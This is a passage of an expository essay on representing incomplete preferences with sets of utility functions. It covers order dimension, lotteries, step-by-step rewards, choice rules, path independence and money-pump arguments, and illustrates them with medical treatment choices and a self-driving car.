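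The problem remains hard even when preferences are as simple as in the symptom example, where no treatment lies between two others in the patient's preferences. Yannakakis showed that, for such preferences, checking whether a given number of rankings is enough is still NP-complete when that number is four or more. *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem* (Felsner and Mustață, 2015) proved the same for three, settling a well-known open problem.

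The order dimension is hard to estimate even roughly. *The Hardness of Approximating the Threshold Dimension, Boxicity and Cubicity* (2009) cites a result by Hegde and Jain that, for menus of N options, no fast method can guarantee an estimate within a factor much smaller than the square root of N, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

Candeal's conditions do not remove this difficulty, because they require suitable rankings to exist but give no quick way to find them. *Partial-conjugates and Dimensionality of Posets* (2014) acknowledges the same limitation in its own characterisation of order dimension. If the designers of a decision aid already know what the patient cares about, they can avoid the search by starting with one function for each concern. They can also accept a larger set than necessary. The search matters more when they have only a record of the patient's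 choices and want to know how many separate concerns those choices reflect.

### Gaps, strict priority and cycles

A set of utility functions ranks one option above another only when every function does, so adding a function can remove a ranking but never create one. If the set ranks a pair of options that the patient does not, we can remove that ranking by adding a function that reverses it and preserves the patient's preferences.

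A finite set of utility functions cannot represent strict priority when the criteria vary continuously. Suppose such a set did represent the preferences of the passenger who puts safety before comfort. If the passenger prefers one trip to another, that trip scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one, so the sum of its scores is higher. If two trips tie, their sums are equal. Since the passenger ranks every pair of trips, the sum would be a single utility function for these preferences, but no such function exists.

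An infinite list of functions fails too. Alcantud and colleagues rescale the functions so that each is bounded, multiply the first by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on, and add the results. The sum is always finite, and it would again be a single utility function.

A passenger who gives safety strict priority over comfort firmly prefers a slightly safer trip, even if it is much less comfortable. Treating safety and comfort as two utility functions, and preferring a trip only when both functions rank it higher, does not capture this preference because it leaves the two trips unranked.

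No set of utility functions can represent a cycle. If x scores at least as high as y on every function, and y at least as high as z, then x scores at least as high as z on every function. Unanimity is therefore always transitive, so it cannot represent the self-driving car's threshold rule, which ranks medium over slow, fast over medium and slow over fast.

Gorno and Monteiro (2021), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, use cycles and strict priority to illustrate a more basic failure, where no single function can give the preferred option a higher number in every pair that the person strictly ranks. For the patient with three symptoms, the number of symptoms a treatment relieves is such a function.

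Cycles need a different rule for combining the functions. Nishimura and Ok (2016), in *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation*, arrange utility functions in groups. In the simplest case, one option is at least as good as another if all the functions in at least one group agree that it is. Suppose three engineers rank the car's speeds as follows, from best to worst:

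- medium, slow, fast
- fast, medium, slow
- slow, fast, medium.

If each pair of engineers forms a group, this rule is majority voting. Two of the three prefer medium to slow, two prefer fast to medium, and two prefer slow to fast, which gives the cycle. Nishimura and Ok prove that groups of functions can represent any preference relation on a very broad class of option sets, as long as the relation ranks each option at least as good as itself.

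In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (2019), Hara, Ok and Riella drop completeness and transitivity from the theory of preferences over lotteries but keep independence. They consider their results especially suitable when the decision-maker is a group, such as a hospital committee.

Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, object that sets of sets of functions require a lot of information. They suggest using functions that each cover only some of the options. Three such functions, each covering two speeds, could represent the car's cycle. But no representation of the cycle can determine how fast the car should drive, because for each of the three speeds, the rule prefers another.

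### What happens when the set is too small

Leaving functions out can only add rankings if adding functions can only remove them. Suppose a decision aid for the patient with three symptoms uses only the first two functions in the table. The aid now ranks PF above N, because PF scores 5 and 4 while N scores 1 and 0. It also ranks P above N and PF above PN. The patient expressed none of these preferences, but the aid presents them in the same way as the patient's own.

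A missing function can also turn a strict preference into a tie. If the aid uses one function for each symptom and its designers leave out nausea, PN and P get the same scores, although the patient prefers PN. In both cases the aid ranks one treatment at least as high as another when the patient does not.

Any set with fewer functions than the order dimension must make this mistake, as long as each function respects the preferences the patient does have. In the example with ten symptoms, each function can put at most one single-symptom treatment above its partner. An aid with three such functions would therefore rank the partner at least as high as the single-symptom treatment in seven or more of the ten pairs, even though the patient cannot compare the two. Better numbers could change which pairs are affected, but there would still be at least seven, so this is a representation failure.

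A single utility function ranks every pair of options, including pairs that a person's preferences leave unranked, and people often use one without noticing this. Hack describes a casino owner who prefers games that are harder to predict, however many outcomes a gambler may bet on at once. One game has three outcomes with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and another has probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The best bet on one outcome wins more often in the first game (60 per cent against 50), but the best bet on two outcomes wins more often in the second (90 per cent against 80), so the owner cannot rank the games. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, is about 1.37 bits for the first game and 1.36 for the second, so a program that maximised entropy would choose the first.

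Designers can also make the opposite mistake of adding a function for something the patient does not care about, such as the colour of a pill. The aid will then fail to rank pairs that the patient can rank easily. This makes the aid less useful, but it does not attribute any new preferences to the patient.

### Why infinite menus matter

Every real menu is finite, so a finite set of utility functions can always represent transitive preferences over it. But designers usually have to choose the functions before they know which menus will come up. In the symptom example, no fixed number of functions is enough for every menu. With strict priority, one function is enough for any finite menu, but no fixed formula works for all of them, so the utility values may have to change when a new option appears.

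The symptom example may seem unrealistic, because it needs ever more symptoms and most patients care about only a few things. But three criteria can cause the same problem. Suppose a patient values treatments by

months + w₁ × functioning + w₂ × independence,

where independence is a score for how much the patient can do without help. An interview gives a best estimate of the two weights and a margin of error, so that the possible weights fill a circle of radius r on a chart of w₁ against w₂. The patient considers one treatment at least as good as another when it scores at least as high for every pair of weights in the circle.

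This rule simplifies to x ≽ y exactly when s(x) − s(y) ≥ r × d, where s is a treatment's score at the best estimate and d is the distance between the two treatments on a chart of functioning against independence. A treatment with a higher s therefore beats one with a lower s only if the two are close enough on the chart.

This rule produces the pattern of n pairs for any n. We can place n treatments with the same s evenly around a circle on the chart of functioning against independence, and give each one a partner near the centre, slightly towards the opposite side. Each partner is then a little further from its own treatment than from the others. If we give all the partners a suitable higher s, each one beats every treatment on the circle except its own. Since n can be as large as we like, no finite set of utility functions can represent the patient's preferences over the whole range of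 treatments.

The problem disappears if each weight has its own lower and upper limit. The possible weights then fill a rectangle, and four weighted sums, one for each corner, represent the preferences exactly. If one treatment scores at least as high as another at all four corners, it also does so everywhere in the rectangle.

Designers who start with a circle can replace it with a polygon, which also needs only one weighted sum per corner. A polygon inside the circle leaves out some possible weights, so it can add rankings that the patient never made. A polygon drawn around the circle includes some extra weights, so it adds no rankings but can leave unranked some pairs that the patient could rank. A decision aid can ask the patient about those pairs.

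## What changes when outcomes are uncertain and unfold over time?

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved that unanimity over a set of utility functions can also represent incomplete preferences over lotteries. Their theorem needs a different continuity axiom because von Neumann and Morgenstern's requires indifference between certain lotteries, and a patient who cannot compare some options may not have that indifference.

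The first patient, who judges treatments by months of life and functioning, shows why. This patient prefers B (36 months at functioning 80) to C (30 months at functioning 70), and C to immediate death. The original axiom requires some gamble between B and death to be exactly as good as C. If the gamble gives B with probability α, it averages 36α months and functioning of 80α. The patient prefers C when α is 5/6 or less, and the gamble when α is 7/8 or more. Between those values, the gamble averages more months than C but less functioning, so the patient cannot rank the two, and no value of α makes them equally good.

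The new axiom requires that if αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αr + (1 − α)s for values of α arbitrarily close to some number, the same preference holds at that number. For complete preferences, it makes little difference which version we use. But Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, found that without completeness the standard sets of axioms are no longer equivalent, and some are more restrictive than others.

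Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the theorem for finitely many outcomes. Preferences that rank every lottery at least as good as itself satisfy transitivity, independence and the new axiom if and only if, for some set U of utility functions,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o) for every u in U.

*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) notes that Aumann considered a similar continuity axiom in 1962 but thought it too strong for his purposes and used a weaker one.

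### The cone of improvements

The theorem's geometric proof also explains when a finite set of functions is enough. Subtracting one lottery's list of probabilities from another's shows how much probability moves between outcomes. Raising the chance of a cure from 10 to 20 per cent is the same change as raising it from 80 to 90 per cent, if the chance of death falls by 10 percentage points in both cases. Independence implies that a patient who considers one of these changes an improvement must also consider the other an improvement.

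To see this, suppose that p ≽ q and that p − q = r − s.

1. By independence, an even mixture of p and s is at least as good as an even mixture of q and s.
2. Since p + s = q + r, the first mixture is the same lottery as an even mixture of r and q.
3. So an even mixture of r and q is at least as good as an even mixture of s and q. By independence again, r ≽ s.

Scaling an improvement up or down gives another improvement, and by transitivity the sum of two improvements is also an improvement. The improvements therefore form a cone, a shape that spreads out from a single point, and p ≽ q exactly when p − q lies in the cone. *Multiperson Utility* (Shapley and Baucells, 1998) uses this correspondence to study incomplete preferences.

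Each utility function divides the space of changes along a flat boundary, with average utility rising on one side and falling on the other. Unanimity keeps only the changes on the rising side of every boundary, so a finite set of functions always gives a cone with finitely many flat faces, like a pyramid. Conversely, any such cone comes from a finite set of functions, usually one per face. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) extends this picture beyond lotteries by building an ordered structure from a person's trade-offs. The admissible utility functions are those that never give an improvement a negative value.

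People rarely state more than a few preferences, and a finite set of utility functions can represent these. *A Model of Procedural Decision Making in the Presence of Risk* (Dubra and Ok, 2002) describes a person who starts with some core rankings and derives others from them using the independence axiom. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that if the core rankings form a finite list, the utility functions that agree with them fill a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The functions at the corners represent all the derived preferences. A decision aid that asks twenty questions and draws only the conclusions that follow from the axioms will therefore never need an infinite set of utility functions, although the patient's full preferences might require one.

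### Three outcomes and four

Suppose an operation can end in a cure, with utility 1, or death, with utility 0. Without it, the patient will live with a disability. They are unsure how good that life would be but put its utility between 0.6 and 0.8. They prefer the operation if the chance of a cure is at least 80 per cent, prefer to decline it if the chance is at most 60 per cent, and otherwise cannot rank the two. Two utility functions represent these preferences, one assigning 0.6 to life with the disability and the other 0.8. We can ignore the values in between because average utility changes at a steady rate across the range, so an option that is at least as good under both functions is also at least as good under every value between them.

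With three outcomes, preferences that satisfy the axioms never need more than three functions. Changes in the three probabilities must add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and we can draw every change on a flat page. A cone on a page is usually a wedge with only two edges, so two functions are usually enough. A patient who cannot rank any two different lotteries is one of the rare cases that need a third.

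Now suppose there are four outcomes: a cure (utility 1), blindness (a), paralysis (b) and death (0). The patient's best estimate of both a and b is 0.6. Either could be wrong by up to 0.2, but they are unlikely both to be wrong by that much, so the possible values fill a disc of radius 0.2 on a chart of a against b. Let Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the increases in the probabilities of cure, blindness and paralysis when we replace q with p. Then p ≽ q exactly when

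Δ₁ + 0.6(Δ₂ + Δ₃) ≥ 0.2√(Δ₂² + Δ₃²).

As with the circle of weights for functioning and independence, the gain at the best estimate must cover a margin for uncertainty. The changes that meet this condition form a round cone. Each utility function sets a flat boundary, which can touch the cone along only one line, so no finite set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly.

### How much does a finite set get wrong?

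Approximating the disc with a few functions spaced evenly around its edge can produce a ranking that the patient does not hold. Suppose the patient must choose between the operation, which either cures or kills, and a treatment with an even chance of blindness or paralysis. The highest average utility for the treatment anywhere in the disc is about 0.741, so the patient prefers the operation only if its chance of a cure is at least about 74.1 per cent. A decision aid with four functions, at the top, bottom, left and right of the disc, would set this threshold at 70 per cent. At a 72 per cent chance of a cure, it would rank the operation higher, although the patient cannot rank the two.

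Adding four more functions between the first four corrects this comparison, but the aid then makes errors for other mixtures of blindness and paralysis. The table gives the largest error in the threshold over all such mixtures.

| Number of functions | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.3 |

Each doubling of the number of functions removes more than 70 per cent of the error. Surgeons rarely know the chance of a cure to within a third of a percentage point, so 16 functions would be good enough here, even though the representation strictly fails.

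More outcomes make approximation harder. With ten disabilities instead of two, the possible utilities could fill a ten-dimensional ball, and the number of functions needed for a given accuracy relative to the ball's radius grows exponentially with the dimension. But a program doesn't have to check functions one by one, because the formula with the square root applies the whole infinite set at once, and a similar formula works for a ball of any dimension. In practice, the difficulty is finding out whether the patient's uncertainty has that shape.

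Round cones can also cause problems when a hospital or a car designer combines several people's preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if people have complete preferences over lotteries, and society's preferences respect their unanimous ones, then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Danan and colleagues extend this result to incomplete preferences. If a technical condition holds, each of society's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each person's set.

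The condition always holds if everyone's cone has finitely many flat faces. The counterexample has four outcomes and two people, one with a single utility function and the other with a set of them that fills a disc. Society can then have a utility function that respects every unanimous preference but is not a weighted sum of the two people's utility functions. Weighted sums can come as close to it as we like, but only if the weights on both people grow without limit.

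### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Survival time can take any value in a range, so the set of possible outcomes is uncountable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether their theorem would still hold on such a set when restricted to simple lotteries, which each have finitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti proved that it does when the set is countable, given a suitable form of continuity. But for every uncountable set, he found preferences that satisfy all the axioms but that no set of utility functions, even an infinite one, can represent.

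For every change that is not an improvement, a representation needs a utility function that gives that change a negative value but gives no improvement a negative value. In Leonetti's counterexamples, some changes that are not improvements are so close to the cone of improvements that no utility function can separate them from it.

This does not contradict the original theorem, which assumes a stricter kind of continuity. That condition defines distances between outcomes and requires preferences to respect limits in which the outcomes themselves shift slightly, such as from 60 months to 60 months and an hour. If survival time has an upper limit and the patient's preferences are continuous in this sense, a representing set exists, so the failure matters less for medicine than it might seem.

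McCarthy and colleagues found another way to rule out the failure without using distances between outcomes. They require a countable list of improvements such that every other improvement is at most a finite multiple of one on the list. They show that this condition, together with independence and a mild form of continuity, is sufficient but not necessary.

A different objection to continuous scales arises when the outcomes are sums of money. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a person with an ordinary, risk-averse utility function turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. *Calibration results for incomplete preferences* (2020) makes a similar criticism of expected utility without completeness and casts doubt on the theory's practical usefulness.

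If every function in the set rejects the small gamble at every level of wealth, each must also reject the large one, so they are unanimous again. This objection is weaker for the choice between an operation and a disability, because we ask about each serious outcome directly instead of inferring its utility from small gambles.

### Unsure what one wants or unsure what will happen

A patient may also be unable to choose because nobody knows how likely a cure is. Suppose one patient knows the operation has a 70 per cent chance of success but cannot say whether the utility of living with the disability is nearer 0.6 or 0.8. Another is sure the utility is 0.7, but available studies put the chance of success anywhere from 65 to 75 per cent. Neither can rank the operation against the disability. Talking to people who live with the disability might help the first patient, while the second needs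 better evidence about the operation.

We can represent the first patient with a set of utility functions and one probability, and the second with a set of probabilities and one utility function. If a third patient is unsure of both, we have to decide which probabilities to pair with which utilities. Suppose one doctor puts the chance of success at 65 per cent and the utility of the disability at 0.6, and another puts them at 75 per cent and 0.7. Both recommend the operation. But if we allow every combination of their probabilities and utilities, we also get a 65 per cent chance paired with a utility of 0.7. That pair favours living with the disability, so the recommendation is no longer unanimous.

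Nau describes both approaches. He finds no compelling axioms for allowing every combination of probabilities and utilities, though this is common when analysts assess the two separately. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane developed the theory of sets of probability-utility pairs in 1995. In 2013, Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni published axioms for incomplete tastes with either complete or incomplete beliefs.

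Sets of probability-utility pairs are harder to handle because the average of two pairs may not be a pair. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether a tumour will respond to a drug. The first gives a 20 per cent chance of a response and values life with a disability at 0.2, while the second gives an 80 per cent chance and values it at 0.8. Each thinks the disability is equally bad whether or not the tumour responds.

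| | Tumour responds | Tumour does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: probability × utility | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Second doctor: probability × utility | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Average divided by average probability (0.5) | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The average describes someone who values the disability at 0.68 if the tumour responds and 0.32 if it does not, which neither doctor believes. Adding this average to the set changes no rankings, because whenever the two doctors rank a pair of options the same way, the average gives that ranking too. Nau shows that the usual axioms guarantee only that the representing set includes at least one true pair, in which the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. He needs a stronger axiom to ensure that the preferences come from true pairs alone.

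Observing people's choices cannot fully separate their beliefs from their tastes. A patient who seems to ignore the possibility that the tumour will respond to treatment may think a response unlikely, or may care less about what happens if it does. Nau regards the usual assumption that utilities have the same scale in every state as untestable. Karni and Vierø nevertheless use a model that makes such assumptions to propose separate measures of how incomplete a person's beliefs and tastes are. They also propose ways to elicit these measures that reward honest answers.

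### Rewards given step by step

Many learning systems receive a reward at each step rather than a utility for a whole course of treatment or a whole journey. The reward is a number that depends on the current state and the action the system takes. The system learns to maximise the expected total reward, often multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay. This approach can fail even when a single utility function represents a person's preferences perfectly.

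Suppose a patient needs two courses of a drug. Drugs X and Y work equally well, but switching between them causes harm that appears only years later. The patient therefore prefers XX and YY to XY and YX, where XY means X first and Y second. A utility function over whole treatments can give XX and YY a utility of 1 and the others 0.

Now suppose a program records only which course the patient is on. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the first and second courses, the totals are

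- XX: r₁(X) + γr₂(X)
- YY: r₁(Y) + γr₂(Y)
- XY: r₁(X) + γr₂(Y)
- YX: r₁(Y) + γr₂(X).

The totals for XX and YY add up to the same amount as those for XY and YX, so XX and YY cannot both beat XY and YX, whatever the rewards are. Using several reward functions and requiring them all to agree does not help, because the same equation holds for each of them. If XX is better than XY on any function, then YY must be worse than YX on that function.

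In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable step-by-step reward. This holds for each of three common ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of sequences of events. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does.

In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the axiom that we must add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four to guarantee such a reward. Roughly, an early step may change how much the future matters only by a fixed discount, and it may not change which future is better. The patient's preferences violate this axiom when the record omits the first drug, because the better second course is whichever drug, X or Y, the patient took first.

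Recording more information in the program's state solves this problem. If the state includes the first drug, the program can receive a reward of 1 for continuing with the same drug and 0 for switching. In principle, if the state includes the entire history, a single reward at the end can reproduce any utility function over finite sequences. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so designers usually try to keep only the parts of the history that matter.

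A reward that depends only on the current situation can miss a serious risk. Suppose an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, runs for two nights. One setting carries a 1 per cent chance of an overdose on both nights and otherwise none. Another carries a 1 per cent chance of an overdose on the first night only and a 1 per cent chance of one on the second night only. The chance of an overdose on each night is 1 per cent with both settings, so any reward that depends only on the current night has the same average for both. Yet only the first setting can cause two overdoses, and a patient might survive one but die after two. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have shown that rewards of this kind cannot express many attitudes to risk. If the pump's software records the first overdose, a reward can penalise the second more heavily.

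## How should a decision be made when the utility functions disagree?

A set of utility functions can leave several options unranked, but a car can take only one route and a patient usually has to start with one treatment. Suppose a patient with a damaged knee can choose between surgery, medication and physiotherapy. One utility function represents the patient's wish for a lasting repair, and the other their wish to stay out of hospital.

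| Treatment | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 10 | 0 |
| Medication | 0 | 10 |
| Physiotherapy | 4 | 4 |

The two functions disagree about every pair of treatments, so we can't rank any of them by requiring unanimity. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and the rules give different answers.

### Four rules for one menu

- Undominated options: keep every option unless another ranks above it by unanimity. This keeps all three treatments.
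- Best on one function: keep every option that comes first on at least one function. This keeps surgery and medication.
- Weighted sum: fix a weight for each function and take the highest total. This picks surgery or medication, depending on the weights.
- Worst case: take the option whose lowest score is highest. This picks physiotherapy, whose lowest score is 4, while the others have a lowest score of 0.

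Suppose one utility function scores surgery 10 and medication 0, the other scores surgery 0 and medication 10, and both score physiotherapy 4. No weighted sum of the two functions picks physiotherapy. If the weights are w and 1 − w, surgery scores 10w, medication scores 10(1 − w) and physiotherapy scores 4, so either surgery or medication always scores at least 5. A coin toss between surgery and medication also beats physiotherapy on both functions, because it averages 5 on each.

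Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, describe the same pattern when the probabilities are uncertain. To put their example in medical terms, suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral, and doctors know only that the chance of each is between 25 and 75 per cent. One drug has a utility of 1 against bacteria and 0 against viruses, a second has the reverse, and a third has 0.4 against both. The worst-case rule picks the third drug, because either of the others could average as little as 0.25. But at every probability, one of the first two drugs averages at least 0.5, so the third is never the best. The economist David Pearce proved in 1984 that whenever no probabilities make an option the best, some random mixture of the other options does better in every state.

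The worst-case rule has another problem when the utility functions are separate, because the zero point of each is arbitrary. If we add 5 to every score on the second function, it still represents the same preferences. But surgery now scores 10 and 5, medication 0 and 15, and physiotherapy 4 and 9, so the rule switches from physiotherapy to surgery. The other three rules still give the same answers. The infection example avoids this problem because all the averages come from one utility function, and moving its zero point shifts them all by the same amount.

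The second rule can reject compromises that are worth keeping. If physiotherapy scored 6 on both functions, it would beat the coin toss, and a weighted sum with equal weights would pick it, but the second rule would drop it because it is not the best on either function. We can keep such compromises by adding every weighted average of the two functions to the set. As with the two doctors who disagreed about a tumour, adding averages changes no unanimous rankings, but it can change which options are best on at least one function. We can therefore learn more about the set from the options the rule keeps than from the unanimous rankings. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of probabilities, there is a menu from which the second rule keeps different options.

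### Consistency from one menu to the next

A choice function takes a set of options and returns the acceptable ones. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) sets out three conditions that we might want a choice function to meet.

- Chernoff: an option that is acceptable from a menu is also acceptable from any smaller menu that includes it.
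- Expansion: an option that is acceptable from each of two menus is also acceptable from the two combined.
- Aizerman: removing unacceptable options from a menu does not make any other unacceptable option acceptable.

The independence axiom also has a version for choice functions. It requires that mixing the same lottery into every option does not change which options are acceptable.

| Rule | Chernoff | Expansion | Aizerman | Independence |
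|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best on one function | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst case | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The second rule fails Expansion in the case of physiotherapy. Physiotherapy ranks above surgery on the second function and above medication on the first, so it is acceptable when compared with either one alone. It is not acceptable when all three treatments are available, because surgery ranks highest on the first function and medication ranks highest on the second.

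The worst-case rule fails independence. It ties surgery and medication because each has a lowest score of 0. Suppose we replace each with an even chance of that treatment or medication. Surgery becomes a coin toss between the two treatments, which averages 5 on both functions, so its lowest score rises to 5. Medication is unchanged and its lowest score is still 0, so the rule no longer ties them.

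Hervé Moulin showed the converse in 1985. If a choice function on a finite set of options meets Chernoff, Expansion and Aizerman, there is a finite set of utility functions for which it keeps exactly the undominated options. If it meets only Chernoff and Aizerman, there is still a finite set of utility functions for which it keeps exactly the options that are best on at least one function.

Philosophers disagree about whether Expansion is reasonable. Seamus Bradley motivates it with a restaurant menu in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (2015). If you would choose steak when the options are steak and fish, and also when they are steak and chicken, you should choose it when all three are available. He prefers the rule that keeps all undominated options.

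Seidenfeld and colleagues instead require that if an option is unacceptable when random mixtures are available, it is unacceptable without them too. The first rule violates this requirement by keeping physiotherapy, which loses to the coin toss. Bradley questions why an unavailable option should count against an available one. His objection is somewhat persuasive in medicine, because few hospitals would toss a coin between surgery and medication, and without the coin toss, a patient can reasonably choose physiotherapy.

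Bradley also warns against assuming that all acceptable options are equally good. A vegetarian rejects every dish with meat but may still prefer some of the remaining dishes to others. In the knee example, if the hospital adds an improved operation that scores 11 and 0, the original surgery is no longer acceptable, but medication still is. If surgery and medication had been equally good, the improved operation would have ruled out both. A decision aid that shows a patient several acceptable treatments should therefore not describe them as equally good.

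### Path independence and the Aizerman–Malishevski theorem

A hospital with a long list of treatments might ask several specialists to draw up shortlists and then choose from the combined shortlists. A choice function C is path independent if the result doesn't depend on how the hospital divides the list. In symbols, for any two menus A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B),

where A ∪ B is the combined menu. According to Danilov and Koshevoy, in *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, Charles Plott introduced the condition as a weaker standard of rationality. It holds exactly when Chernoff and Aizerman both hold, so all four rules in the table satisfy it.

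The self-driving car's slack rule picks the fastest speed whose risk is close enough to the lowest available, so its choice can depend on the order in which the car compares speeds. If the car compares all three speeds at once, the rule picks medium. But if the car first compares medium with fast, the rule picks fast, and when the car then compares fast with slow, the rule picks slow.

In 1981, Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski announced a theorem about choice functions that pick at least one option from every menu drawn from a finite set of options. Such a choice function C is path independent if and only if there are utility functions u₁, …, uₘ, none of which gives two options the same score, such that for every menu A, C(A) consists of the options in A that are best on at least one of them.

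Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, begin their proof of the harder half by building the rankings from the choices. We start with the full menu, remove one of the acceptable options and rank it first. Then we remove an acceptable option from what is left, rank it second, and continue until nothing remains. We repeat this for every possible order of removal.

1. Suppose x comes first among the options in a menu S on one of these rankings. When we removed x, it was acceptable from a menu that still included all of S. By Chernoff, x is acceptable from S.
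2. Now suppose x is acceptable from S. Let T be the largest menu from which the person makes the same choice as from S. We can reach T from the full menu by removing only acceptable options. If we then remove x, it ranks above everything else in T, and so above everything else in S.

The second step can always continue toward T because every larger menu has an acceptable option outside T. If one did not, removing its options outside T would not change the choice. That larger menu would then give the same choice as S, so T would not be the largest menu that does.

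Suppose that, for the knee patient, surgery and medication are acceptable when all three treatments are available, and both options are acceptable when only two are available. We can remove surgery or medication first, and then the remaining two treatments in either order, which gives four rankings. The ranking surgery, physiotherapy, medication and its reverse are enough to reproduce these choices, and they are the rankings given by the patient's two utility functions.

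The number of utility functions needed depends on the rule that combines them. If the patient finds all three treatments acceptable, the first rule requires only two functions. The second requires three, because each treatment must rank first on at least one function.

No set of utility functions can reproduce the slack rule's choices by keeping the options that each function ranks highest, because those choices are not path independent. The threshold rule that ranks the three speeds in a cycle fails the theorem's other condition, because it leaves the car with no acceptable speed.

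Path independence also matters if a program chooses at random from the acceptable options. We would not expect a new option to make any existing option more likely to be chosen. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) shows that, when the program picks with probabilities proportional to fixed weights, this expectation holds only if the acceptable options come from a path-independent choice function. The slack rule violates it, since adding slow to a menu of medium and fast raises the chance of medium from 0 to 100 per cent.

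*Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences and Their Applications* (2025) reports that a single utility function can reproduce path-independent choices if it scores sets of options instead of single options and satisfies a condition called ordinal concavity. That may be useful to a school, which can admit every student it picks, but the knee patient still has to decide between surgery and medication.

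### Asking a person to decide

A program can also hand the choice to a person. Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person, who either lets it carry out its proposal or switches it off. If the person always picks the better of these two options, the result is at least as good as if the robot had decided alone, as long as asking has no downside of its own.

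We can use the knee example to estimate how much delay is acceptable. Suppose the two functions share a scale, and the program thinks the patient is equally likely to settle on either one after a conversation. If it picks surgery or medication without asking, the patient gets 10 or 0, which averages 5. If it asks, the patient gets 10 minus the points lost to the delay, so asking is better as long as the delay loses fewer than 5 points. But a patient in a hurry might choose the wrong treatment. If that happens 30 per cent of the time, asking averages 7 before subtracting the loss from the delay, so it is better only if the delay loses fewer than 2 points.

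A decision about a knee can usually wait a week, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 140 metres in the five seconds a driver might take to respond. The car has to steer and brake in some way during that time, so deferring to the driver requires a fallback. The designers need another rule to choose that fallback, and they have to choose it before the journey starts, when they know less about the situation than the driver would.

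The person may not be able to rank the options either. Benavoli and colleagues point out that people who have to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different occasions. A program that treats each answer as a firm preference would conclude that the person is irrational. If the patient chooses surgery today, the program can go ahead with surgery without recording that the patient prefers it to medication. (A later section discusses when a learning system has reason to defer.)

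### Can someone exploit incomplete preferences?

The most common argument for completeness is that a person with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of choices that each seem acceptable. Suppose the knee patient is booked for surgery, which scores 10 and 0. The hospital offers medication instead, and the patient may accept, because they don't rank either treatment above the other. The hospital then offers surgery at a later date, which scores 9 and 0. The patient can't rank this against medication either, so they may accept again. They have then exchanged their original surgery for a worse option.

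Philosophers call such a sequence a money pump, because a trader could profit from each round. If every round delayed surgery further and lowered the patient's score on the first function by one point, nine rounds would reduce it from 10 to 1. Such losses can occur without anyone exploiting the decision-maker. For example, a navigation program that cannot rank a safer route against a faster one might keep switching between them as traffic changes and lose a minute each time.

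One reply is that the patient's preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. Someone with circular preferences is worse off because they strictly prefer each new offer to what they have. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Richard Bradley argues that rationality requires only Suzumura consistency, which allows incomplete preferences but rules out circles that contain a strict preference. The knee patient's preferences meet this condition. However, this reply is little help to the designer of a program that picks at random among acceptable options. If the program tosses a coin at each offer, it has a one-in-four chance of accepting both swaps in the first round.

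A better reply is to change the rule. Elliott Thornley has suggested that people with incomplete preferences can protect themselves by never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. The patient who gave up the original surgery for medication would then refuse the later surgery date. Sami Petersen has developed a formal rule for choosing over time and argues that it protects people with incomplete preferences from this kind of loss. The patient could also avoid the loss by choosing a whole plan at the start. Keeping the booking scores 10 and 0, switching to medication scores 0 and 10, and switching twice scores 9 and 0. Keeping the booking beats switching twice by unanimity, so the patient would never choose the plan of switching twice.

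Johan Gustafsson, who defends the exploitation argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen, not on the past. Suppose a hospital offers the later surgery to two patients who are both taking medication and have the same preferences. The first patient once turned down an earlier date, but the second never had the chance. Thornley's rule forbids the first patient to accept and allows the second to, although they face the same options with the same consequences.

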